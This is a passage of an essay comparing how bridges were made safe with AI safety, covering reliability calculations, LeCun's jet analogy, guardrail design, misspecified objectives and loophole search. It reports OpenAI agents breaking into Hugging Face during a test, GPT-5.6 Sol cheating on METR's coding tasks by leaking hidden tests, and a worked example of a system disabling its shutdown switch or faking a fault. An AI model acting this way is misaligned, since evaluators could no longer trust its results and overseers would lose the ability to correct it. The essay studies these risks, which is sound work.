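The calculated failure probability is only as accurate as the numbers and assumptions behind it, including the designer's estimate of the loads. If an overlooked load raises the true mean load on the girder in the example from 100 to 200, β falls to zero and the girder is as likely to fail as to hold. Bouch made this kind of mistake when he estimated the wind on the Tay.

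Engineers learned about loads by measuring them. Vose reports that a Dublin engineer named Stoney packed 58 people into 57 square feet to find out how much a crowd weighs, and got nearly 150 pounds per square foot. The traffic loads in the modern American code come from about 9,000 trucks that surveyors weighed in Ontario in 1975, mostly ones that looked heavily loaded.

The formula also requires load and strength to be independent. Suppose heavy traffic wears bridges out, so the bridges with the greatest loads tend to be the weakest. If the correlation between load and strength in the example were −0.5, the standard deviation of the margin would rise from 28.3 to 34.6, and β would fall to about 2.9. The failure probability would be about 2 in 1,000, nearly ten times higher, even though the designer's measured means and standard deviations for load and strength would still be correct.

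Loads can also depend more directly on how the bridge itself moves. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, the deck began to move sideways, and people fell into step with it to keep their balance. Their steps pushed the bridge further, which made more people walk in step. Officials closed the bridge after three days, and engineers took until February 2002 to fix the problem. A test with a crowd standing still, however heavy, would not have revealed it. In 1999, before the Paris footbridge opened, testers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose dangerous vibrations, but it still swayed on its first day.

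Finally, materials must behave in service as they did in the tests. The statistics on strength come from laboratory and field experiments, but steel in a bridge rusts and cracks for decades. If the mean strength of the example girder fell from 200 to 170, the failure probability would rise to about 7 in 1,000. Designers can allow for wear that engineers already understand, but inspectors have to find hidden cracks like the one in the Silver Bridge, and even they could not have seen that one without taking the joint apart.

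These weaknesses are where real bridges tend to fail. Joachim Scheer, a German engineer who collected hundreds of cases, found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation" (quoted in *Failed Bridges*, happypontist's 2010 review of his book). Usually, nobody had considered some possibility, or someone had been rash. So a target of 2 in 10,000 is useful for deciding how thick to make a girder, but it shouldn't be read as the chance that a bridge will kill somebody.

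### Specialists inside the profession

Some civil engineers specialize in keeping bridges from falling down, so the remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down is not literally true. Specialists in structural reliability study how strength and load vary and work out what margins a code should require. Wind engineers test model bridges in wind tunnels. Robert Scanlan, one of the most important wind engineers, had a doctorate in mathematics and physics and had worked in aviation. He found a way to describe how a deck's own movement changes the force of the wind on it, the effect that designers had overlooked at Tacoma Narrows. Forensic engineers investigate collapses. The American Society of Civil Engineers' forensic council began studying the rise in structural failures in the 1980s. According to Machine Design's *Why bridges fail* (2007), one problem the council noticed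 was that designers were losing control over how builders carried out their plans.

Someone who thinks AI safety needs no separate field can accept all of this and reply that these specialists are members of the engineering profession, not a rival movement of people worried about bridges. In 1843, according to American Scientist, the engineer William Rankine gave the Institution of Civil Engineers a paper on why railway axles broke without warning and how to prevent it. After repeated disasters, the American Society of Civil Engineers appointed a committee in 1875 on how to avert them, and the committee recommended standard loads for designers to use. Scanlan came to bridges from aviation, but his results became part of bridge engineering.

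Ordinary designers also benefit from this research without having to repeat it. The code expresses the reliability calculations as simple multipliers. For the main strength check, a designer multiplies the expected traffic load by 1.75, adds the other loads with their own multipliers, and makes sure the total does not exceed a slightly reduced figure for the member's strength. The AISC handbook describes the probability theory as "invisible to the designer". Students also learn from the collapses through UNC Charlotte's *Bridge failure cases*, a teaching collection that runs from the Dee Bridge to a Canadian overpass from which lumps of concrete had been falling just before it collapsed.

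This reply is right about where the specialists belong, and it fits Russell's wish that safety should be part of AI, but it does not show that a field can do without them. A designer who uses 1.75 is relying on people who spent years studying trucks and girders, much as the design offices in the food-processor case relied on injury specialists for their lock. If AI developers are to work as bridge designers do, somebody has to do the equivalent research first, whether or not their job title mentions safety.

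Engineers did not bring about all of these changes by themselves. Vose, an engineer, took his case to the Massachusetts legislature because he thought bridges would not improve until the law changed. He wanted officials to be personally accountable for the bridges in their charge, because he thought a town facing heavy damages would soon start inspecting (lawmakers now face similar choices about liability for AI). The inquiries into the Tay and Quebec collapses were official, and national inspection standards came from Congress.

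Today the law and the profession are hard to separate. The publishers of the AISC handbook warn readers not to apply it to a particular bridge unless a licensed engineer or architect has checked that it is suitable. Engineers and state highway departments develop the bridge code through AASHTO's committees, and federal regulations make particular editions compulsory. AASHTO published a tenth edition in 2024. *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards* (Burrows, 2026) gave designers federal approval to use it in March 2026, but the editions already named in the regulations are still the required ones.

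## Why do some AI researchers expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe?

Bridges became safe over roughly a century of collapses, inquiries and stricter codes. Some AI researchers expect their own field to follow a similar path, with competent engineers making AI safe through their ordinary work. The strongest version of this predictive claim is that, although AI can be dangerous and engineers make mistakes, developers will build weak systems before powerful ones, see the weak ones fail in small ways, and have both the knowledge and the motive to correct each failure before going further.

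The most persistent defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion to build a different kind of AI. LeCun usually compares AI to jet engines.

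### LeCun's comparison with turbojets

In a May 2023 interview with the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다*, LeCun said that aircraft became safe because engineers spent decades trying things and correcting them, and that AI would need the same process. He wanted governments to regulate consumer products but not research, because researchers had to keep working on AI to find out how to make it safer. At a press event that year, which BANG Showbiz covered in *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears*, he compared asking about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

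LeCun returned to the theme in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he replied that developers first needed at least a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat. In the same post, he imagined someone in 1925 demanding a way to control airliners that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that such airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering and iterative refinement, which means building a technology, observing its failures and correcting the design.

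LeCun has not changed his mind since. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, according to the Korean site iNews24. Earlier that month, he talked to Fortune about the summer's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called them "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, but the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

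LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but his point is awkward for defenders of the predictive claim. If the incidents were preventable, they need to explain why some of the best-paid engineers in the world did not prevent them. LeCun says many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, their ordinary work was not competent where it mattered, and the predictive claim applies to better engineers than the ones who were running the tests.

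By November he was questioning motives. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes a post in which he accused Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers so that governments would ban freely available models. Even if true, the accusation would not affect the argument about jets, which depends on several separate premises.

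### Safety before the machine exists

LeCun thinks engineers cannot make a machine safe before they have a design for it. In a TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise in subjects like thermodynamics. He called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that nobody had begun to solve, because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system.

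This argument has a lot of merit. Someone who set out in 1925 to make transatlantic jets safe would probably have spent years on the wrong problems. But LeCun's other date, 1930, weakens his argument. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January of that year and first ran an engine in 1937. In those seven years, anyone who took the patent seriously could have asked what would happen if a turbine blade snapped at full speed, and whether the casing would stop it.

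Some of the work that made jets safe did not depend on the jet engine. In 1926 the US Congress gave the Department of Commerce the job of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, so the United States already had accident investigators when jets arrived.

AI developers may also already have the machine they need to make safe. LeCun argues that large language models (LLMs), which now run agents as well as chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. In a Paris lecture reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he described them as very limited. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says that they do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. But an agent with this limitation may be more dangerous because of it if users have given the agent access to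 their computers. The companies that build such agents already have a design, so they can't use the 1925 argument as a reason to wait.

### Learning from crashes

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account of how jets became safe, saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths over the years". The note doesn't refute LeCun, who never said that refinement was painless. But a reader who hears that AI will become safe as aircraft did may not realise that the forecast includes fatal accidents along the way.

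The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows that refining a design requires finding out why it failed. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets, the makers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash, and flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up and killed 21. This time the authorities withdrew the aircraft until investigators knew what had happened. They put a Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The metal eventually cracked from fatigue, and designers of later airliners knew what to avoid.

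Refinement worked in this case because the failures were visible, survivable and attributable. Nobody could overlook the loss of an airliner. The crashes were terrible for the people on board and their families, but the engineers, the airlines and almost all of their passengers were still there to benefit from the lesson. Investigators could also trace the crashes to a design feature that engineers could change. The weeks between March and April show that when engineers can see something is wrong but can't trace the cause, they may correct the wrong thing.

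AI failures are often much less visible than a plane crash. In an interview with TIME, LeCun cited Facebook's software for finding hate speech as a success. He said it had automatically caught about 25 per cent of hate speech five years before the interview and 95 per cent by the year before it. That is impressive refinement, but Facebook's published figure of this kind is a share of the posts the company acted on, so it leaves out hate speech that neither the software nor any user reported. Internal documents made public in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. LeCun himself said that the early software missed a lot in languages with little training data, which caused trouble in countries with ethnic conflict. The failures were probably easiest to overlook in the countries where they did the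 most harm.

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a failure that had gone unnoticed. During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound scan showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told them that the spots were a sign of Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. They could find out for certain with a procedure that had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the baby. Jordan looked up the research behind the risk estimate and found a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the newer machine used for his wife's scan was picking up specks of noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived.

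The Jordans declined the procedure and had a healthy daughter. Jordan estimated that thousands of people around the world had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly. Every part of the system had worked as intended. The hospital had noticed the rise in diagnoses, but nobody connected it with the machine until a patient's husband happened to be a statistician.

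Jordan writes that people built bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some fell in ways their builders had not foreseen. He thinks today's large systems of data, software and human decisions are at that stage. He expects a proper engineering discipline to emerge, but he thinks people still have to create it, while Pinker and LeCun are more inclined to assume that developers already have it.

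Attribution may be the hardest of these requirements for AI, since the developers of a trained model did not write the part that went wrong. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* summarises a note in which Bengio says that trainers may think they are rewarding one behaviour when they are also rewarding another they have not noticed. He adds that a model may act to preserve itself without being given that goal, and that imitating human writing may reinforce the tendency. When a model misbehaves, its developers can train it further until the behaviour stops in their tests. But if they don't know what produced the behaviour, they are in the same position as the Comet's makers in March 1954, who had modified the aircraft without knowing why it had crashed.

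### Gradual progress and large mistakes

LeCun would reply that the early mistakes will be small. In Seoul he argued that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He has made the same point against Eliezer Yudkowsky. As LeCun understands him, Yudkowsky believes developers will switch on a superintelligent machine without testing it and immediately lose control. LeCun told TIME that doing so would be like filling the first transatlantic jet with a thousand people and hoping for the best.

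He is right that developers test their systems, and gradual progress makes it more likely that they will get some warning. But a technology's failures may still suddenly get much worse, as suspension bridge designers learned when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

A mistake is also more likely to stay small if someone can withdraw the product. Airlines could stop flying the Comet because they knew where every Comet was. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly switch it off or restrict its use. But if anyone can download the model's parameters, as with an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall the copies. According to NDTV, Amodei told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that control of such a model is "entirely out of your hands".

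LeCun is one of the best-known advocates of open models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports his argument that open software has historically been safer because more people examine it. The argument is serious and bears directly on refinement, since outsiders who can study a model will find faults that its makers missed or chose not to disclose. But openness also makes faults harder to correct, because people who want the dangerous version can keep it after the developer publishes a safer one. For ordinary bugs, the extra scrutiny is probably worth more than being able to recall a release, but I doubt this holds for a model that could help someone do great damage in a week.

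### Guardrails in LeCun's architecture

LeCun does not rely on refinement alone. He also has a design in mind that he thinks would make AI safe by construction. Its main component is a world model, a learned system that predicts what will happen if it takes a particular action. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe how it works. Write s(t) for the state of the world at time t, and a(t) for an action under consideration. The world model is a function f that predicts the next state:

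s(t + 1) = f(s(t), a(t))

By applying f repeatedly, the system can predict where a whole sequence of actions would lead without carrying out any of them. It then searches for a good sequence. Each candidate has a cost C, which is lower the better the predicted result fits the task. LeCun's guardrails are further conditions that the makers fix in advance. We can write each one as a function g that is zero or negative when a predicted state is acceptable and positive when it is not. The system then has to find the actions that

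minimise C, subject to g(s(t)) ≤ 0 for every guardrail g and every time t

Suppose a household robot has to carry a kettle of boiling water across a kitchen in as few seconds as possible. One guardrail requires the kettle to stay at least a metre from any person. The quickest route takes 8 seconds but passes 0.4 metres from a man at the sink. Another takes 11 seconds and passes 1.3 metres from him. The robot rules out the quickest route because it breaks the guardrail, and takes the slower one.

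Suppose instead that the makers had only added a penalty of 4 seconds for every metre by which the kettle comes too close. The quick route is 0.6 metres too close, so its total is 8 + 4 × 0.6 = 10.4. That is less than the slower route's 11, so the robot takes the quick route and carries the kettle too close to the man. A bigger penalty would fix the problem in this kitchen, but a large enough saving of time would outweigh any fixed penalty. LeCun's design has a real advantage here, because no saving of time can outweigh a guardrail.

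However, the guarantee covers only what the world model predicts. If the model fails to register a toddler under the table, the route past the table still satisfies the guardrail. Searching for the quickest plan makes such errors worse. If a busy house has a thousand dangerous short cuts and the model wrongly classifies one in a hundred of them as safe, about ten will get through. The robot will take one of these, because they are quicker than the safe routes. A more thorough search would find more of these mistakes, so a more capable planner could be less safe with the same world model.

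LeCun's favoured world model architecture, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), poses a further difficulty because it predicts in a simplified representation that leaves out whatever cannot be predicted, such as the texture of a carpet. This makes prediction much easier, but a guardrail can only test for things the representation has kept. Developers would therefore have to make sure the representation never discards a detail that somebody's safety depends on.

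Somebody must also write the guardrails. LeCun told TIME that this is easier than people think because it is somewhat like designing laws for people. I don't find that very reassuring, because legislators leave gaps, clever people profit from them, and closing them can take years. The rule about the kettle has a gap too, since it doesn't stop the robot from leaving the kettle on the floor, where a child could pull it over. LeCun seems to accept that work remains, since Digital Watch reports that he said in July 2025 that how to design guardrails against intrinsically dangerous actions was "not a solved problem".

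The larger limitation is that most AI companies are not building LeCun's architecture. Brown University (2026) quotes his complaint that the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. Even if guardrails by construction would make AI safe, they don't protect people who use systems without them. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, discussed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to correct a model's behaviour. In Seoul, though, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. That may not be enough, because, as he told Manyika, users will always ask questions that were not in the training set, and the model's answers can then be nonsense. He was talking about stupid answers, but dangerous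 ones could get through in the same way.

### The robot that cooks the cat

Developers also have a commercial reason to make AI safe. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Stuart Russell imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. After one or two such incidents, he said, people would lose confidence and stop buying the robots. He expected an industry to develop around teaching machines human values, with "a huge economic incentive to get it right".

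The history of self-driving cars gives this argument some support. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which had avoided a comparable scandal, kept expanding. The enormous cost of the research and other factors also contributed to these decisions, but managers in the industry could see that safety mattered to the business.

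As with the cat, these accidents were easy to see and to blame on a particular product. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, as with the vans outside the school, or when nobody can tell which product caused it. Liability law can strengthen the incentive. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a commentary that compares AI companies with carmakers, points out that the prospect of recalls and lawsuits makes safety testing a business decision as well as a moral one. A carmaker's incentive to fit good brakes therefore comes partly from courts and regulators. When LeCun compared AI with jetliners in 2025, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic similarly objected that aviation is heavily regulated and AI hardly at all.

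The same commentary quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whose advice about an unsafe product was "just don't release it". LeCun similarly wrote in 2023 that, at worst, developers would fail to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. Both arguments hold only if an AI system can do no harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a product to release.

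Russell raised another doubt in the same interview. Even if the industry succeeded in making household robots that behaved well, he said he did not know whether more intelligent versions would continue to do so, or whether each generation would need a more accurate account of what people value. Sales figures would show a company that customers were happy with this year's robot, but they would be little help in answering that question.

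### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case than LeCun's in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their argument leaves open whether current methods could produce very capable systems, and it does not depend on a new architecture. They mainly argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work are separate processes, and that the last two are slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and correct faults.

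One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program from the American company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own evaluation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think difficulties like this explain why organisations adopt AI slowly in serious work. But hospitals had already adopted this program before outside researchers showed how badly it performed, so slow adoption helps only if someone uses the time to check how well the AI works.

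Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with many safety researchers about where the safeguards belong. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in the filters that screen incoming mail. They recommend controlling AI systems with methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program access only to what it needs. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes fits this view well, and the incidents of 2026 broadly fit it too, if better containment would have stopped them.

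Their prediction has conditions that people who cite the title tend to forget. They say that market forces will not always be enough and that regulators should fill the gaps. They also want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb the failures that do occur. This is close to what happened with bridges, and it means they do not expect engineers to manage on their own.

The essay's weak point is its reliance on slow adoption. The delay protects hospitals and power stations from a system they have not yet installed. It gives less protection against a system that can act over the internet, because such a system can harm organisations that never adopted it, as when agents attacked Hugging Face.

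### How common the view is

Surveys suggest that AI researchers are divided, though none of the questions matches the predictive claim exactly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question presented the argument from Russell's 2014 Edge comment that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective could produce very bad results. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

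LeCun could accept much of this. He also calls safety a complicated problem, and he disagreed with the researcher who left OpenAI about its urgency. He would find it harder to accept the answers about extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 10 per cent. An engineer who estimated a 10 per cent chance that a new bridge would collapse would not be allowed to open it. The survey result should be treated with some caution, because only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and differently worded questions produced a median of 5 per cent.

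Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined why experts disagree, using a much smaller sample of 111 AI experts. Their answers fell into two groups, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some experts' views in either direction.

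Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know least about the arguments for worrying. People who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it, so it would be easy to make too much of this finding. Still, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources or protection from being switched off.

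## What changes when the thing built pursues goals?

Critics of the bridge comparison think that goal-directed systems differ enough from bridges to undermine the prediction that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. They argue that the makers will always leave something out of the objective, and that a system searching for high scores will tend to find whatever they got wrong. The system may then have a reason to stop them from correcting it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Bridge designers don't need this idea, because a bridge doesn't select what to do, and few of the experts in Field's survey had heard of it.

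### What the objective leaves out

In a 2020 debate recorded by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker repeatedly argued that it would be absurd to give a powerful machine a single goal. Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring", because a system with many goals still has to rank possible outcomes from best to worst. Suppose a taxi company's software has two goals, saving time and saving fuel, and combines them into one score by counting each pound spent on fuel as two minutes. A 30-minute trip that burns £4 of fuel scores 38 and a 25-minute trip that burns £7 scores 39, so the software picks the slower trip because its score is lower.

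Russell thought no such ranking would fully match what people want. An objective with a thousand terms would probably need another million that had never occurred to anyone. Lists of human values cover the things people already argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They leave out the colour of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell said that an optimiser typically pushes omitted things to extreme values because this lets it do better on the listed ones.

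*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same point in economic terms. An employee may have interests that conflict with his employer's, whereas an AI system has only the objectives people program into it. On this view, conflict still arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. That is too strong as a general rule, since the rules of chess fully define winning, but it is plausible for most tasks outside games.

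In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving things a person cares about out of a robot's objective does serious damage. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. She gives the robot an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot raises that objective as far as it can. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

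They first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into a listed attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, and that no value can fall below zero.

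| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The designers' list of attributes was right at the start, because a little more revenue or engagement was worth more than what was lost to gain it. The same list was wrong after the middle stage, but anyone who had reviewed the system up to that point would have reported a success.

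The loss here is modest because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases, in which the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low. The theorem requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, that the person never changes the objective, and that the robot optimises it completely. It also requires a condition called compactness, which here means roughly that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are usually enough to meet this condition.

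The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. This is reasonable for space on a web page, money, land and energy, but less so for the colour of the sky, because a machine making paper clips would gain nothing by turning the sky orange unless that helped it make paper clips. So the theorem supports Russell's claim about values that compete with the objective for resources, but gives no reason to expect extremes in other values. It also doesn't establish how long the damage takes.

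Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, so that each gain in its score is a real gain for the person. This is hard to build because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time listing what matters most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. LeCun could fairly cite this result as support for iterative refinement, but the method works only while people can keep revising the objective.

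Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, doubts that we should expect AI systems to leave out some of what humans value. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she suggests that people who try to write down human values are like a child who draws a face from memory and may forget the nose. She suggests that a system that learned values from examples would get them roughly right, just as a network trained on photographs of faces almost never omits the nose.

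This is a good answer to Russell's point about lists, but it is weaker once a system starts optimising for what it has learned. A program that searches for the picture a face recogniser scores highest may find a pattern that no person would take for a face, much as the household robot's planner would pick the shortcuts that its world model had misjudged.

### Searching for loopholes

Suppose a planning system considers 10,000 plans, and each has a 2 in 10,000 chance of hiding a harmful loophole, meaning a way to score well that the makers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. This is the same small probability that the American bridge code accepts for a girder. A system that chose a plan at random would run a risk of 2 in 10,000. But if the plans are independent, the chance that at least one of them hides a loophole is

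1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000 ≈ 0.86

If loopholes score higher than honest plans, the system will choose one whenever it finds one, so its risk is about 86 per cent. A weaker system that considered only 1,000 plans would have a risk of about 18 per cent with the same objective. To bring the stronger system's risk back down to 2 in 10,000, its makers would have to cut the chance of a loophole in each plan to about 2 in 100 million.

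The calculation exaggerates the danger if the plans resemble one another. If they fell into 100 groups of near copies, and the copies in each group shared their flaws, the chance of finding a loophole would be only about 2 per cent. The assumption about scores matters even more, because the search favours a harmful plan only when the objective rates it too highly. If a harmful plan scores no better than the others, the system is no more likely to choose it than if it picked at random.

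Lorry drivers don't try thousands of arrangements on a bridge to find the one that puts the most strain on its weakest joint, so an engineer can reasonably treat the load as a random quantity, as the reliability formula does.

Specialists in computer security can't make that assumption. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with a network under an enemy's control, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". One of their examples is a prepaid electricity meter that customers topped up with coded tokens. The designers protected the value on the token but not the code for the tariff, so a forger could set a price of a fraction of a cent per unit and keep a meter running almost for ever. Accidental damage to a token would hardly ever have produced a valid and very low tariff, but a customer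 who wanted free electricity had a reason to look for one.

Needham had made a mistake of this kind himself. In 1978 he helped design an exchange of messages that let two people prove their identities over a network. But an attacker could relay messages between two people and convince one of them that he was the other. The mathematician John Conway described a similar trick for postal chess, in which someone plays white against one grandmaster and black against another, and seems to play brilliantly by passing each one's moves to the other. The core of the 1978 exchange is only three messages long, but the flaw went unnoticed for 17 years. A similar flaw in another system lasted for 12 years.

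*Schneider on Security* draws a related contrast between attackers, who have incentives, and the thunderstorms or stray particles that make components fail. The difference affects how much protection backups provide. If three independent checks each miss one random fault in a hundred, only one fault in a million gets past all three. But an attacker will look for a fault that all three miss, and if there is one, he can use it every time.

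An AI system that searches widely and favours whatever scores best has this effect even if it isn't hostile. AI safety is still engineering, but this moves it into a different branch, security. Security engineers do make systems safer, and Anderson and Needham report that most real thefts from banks and utilities relied on blunders in design and management that better practice could have prevented. But security specialists still expect to find serious flaws in designs that experts have approved, which is a problem for anyone who expects AI to become as safe as bridges.

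### A model that cheated on its test

A recent measurement shows how much a loophole can distort a score. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

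METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

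METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because this removed the data from several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model could do.

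The result shows reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The marking software rewarded passed tests, and the model found ways to pass them without solving the problem. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could do 270 hours of honest work. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If METR had not looked for cheating, the same marks would have suggested that the model was a far more capable programmer.

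METR also cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have reduced the problem, as defenders of ordinary engineering would expect. But the tasks were narrow and their makers knew what they wanted, so this was a fairly easy case for writing a good objective.

### Why a system might resist correction

People can close a loophole they discover if the system lets them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper argues that a rational system has an incentive to resist correction by default, because being shut down or given new goals would usually stop it from achieving its current goals.

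A system that pursues a goal can have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Suppose a warehouse system scores one point for each parcel it sends and would send 10,000 in a week. The operators find a fault and plan to switch it off for repairs, which would reduce that week's total by 1,000. If disabling the switch would take as long as sending five parcels, the system scores 9,995 by disabling it and 9,000 by allowing the repairs.

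The makers could add a bonus for accepting a shutdown. A bonus of 500 is too small, because cooperating would score 9,500, less than the 10,000 for a week of uninterrupted work. With a bonus of 2,000, cooperating scores 11,000, so the system does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by faking a fault. A bonus of 1,000 removes both problems, but the makers would need to know in advance exactly how many points a shutdown will lose. Even then, the system would have no reason to repair the switch if it broke. Soares and colleagues analysed ways of removing such incentives and found none that met all their requirements.

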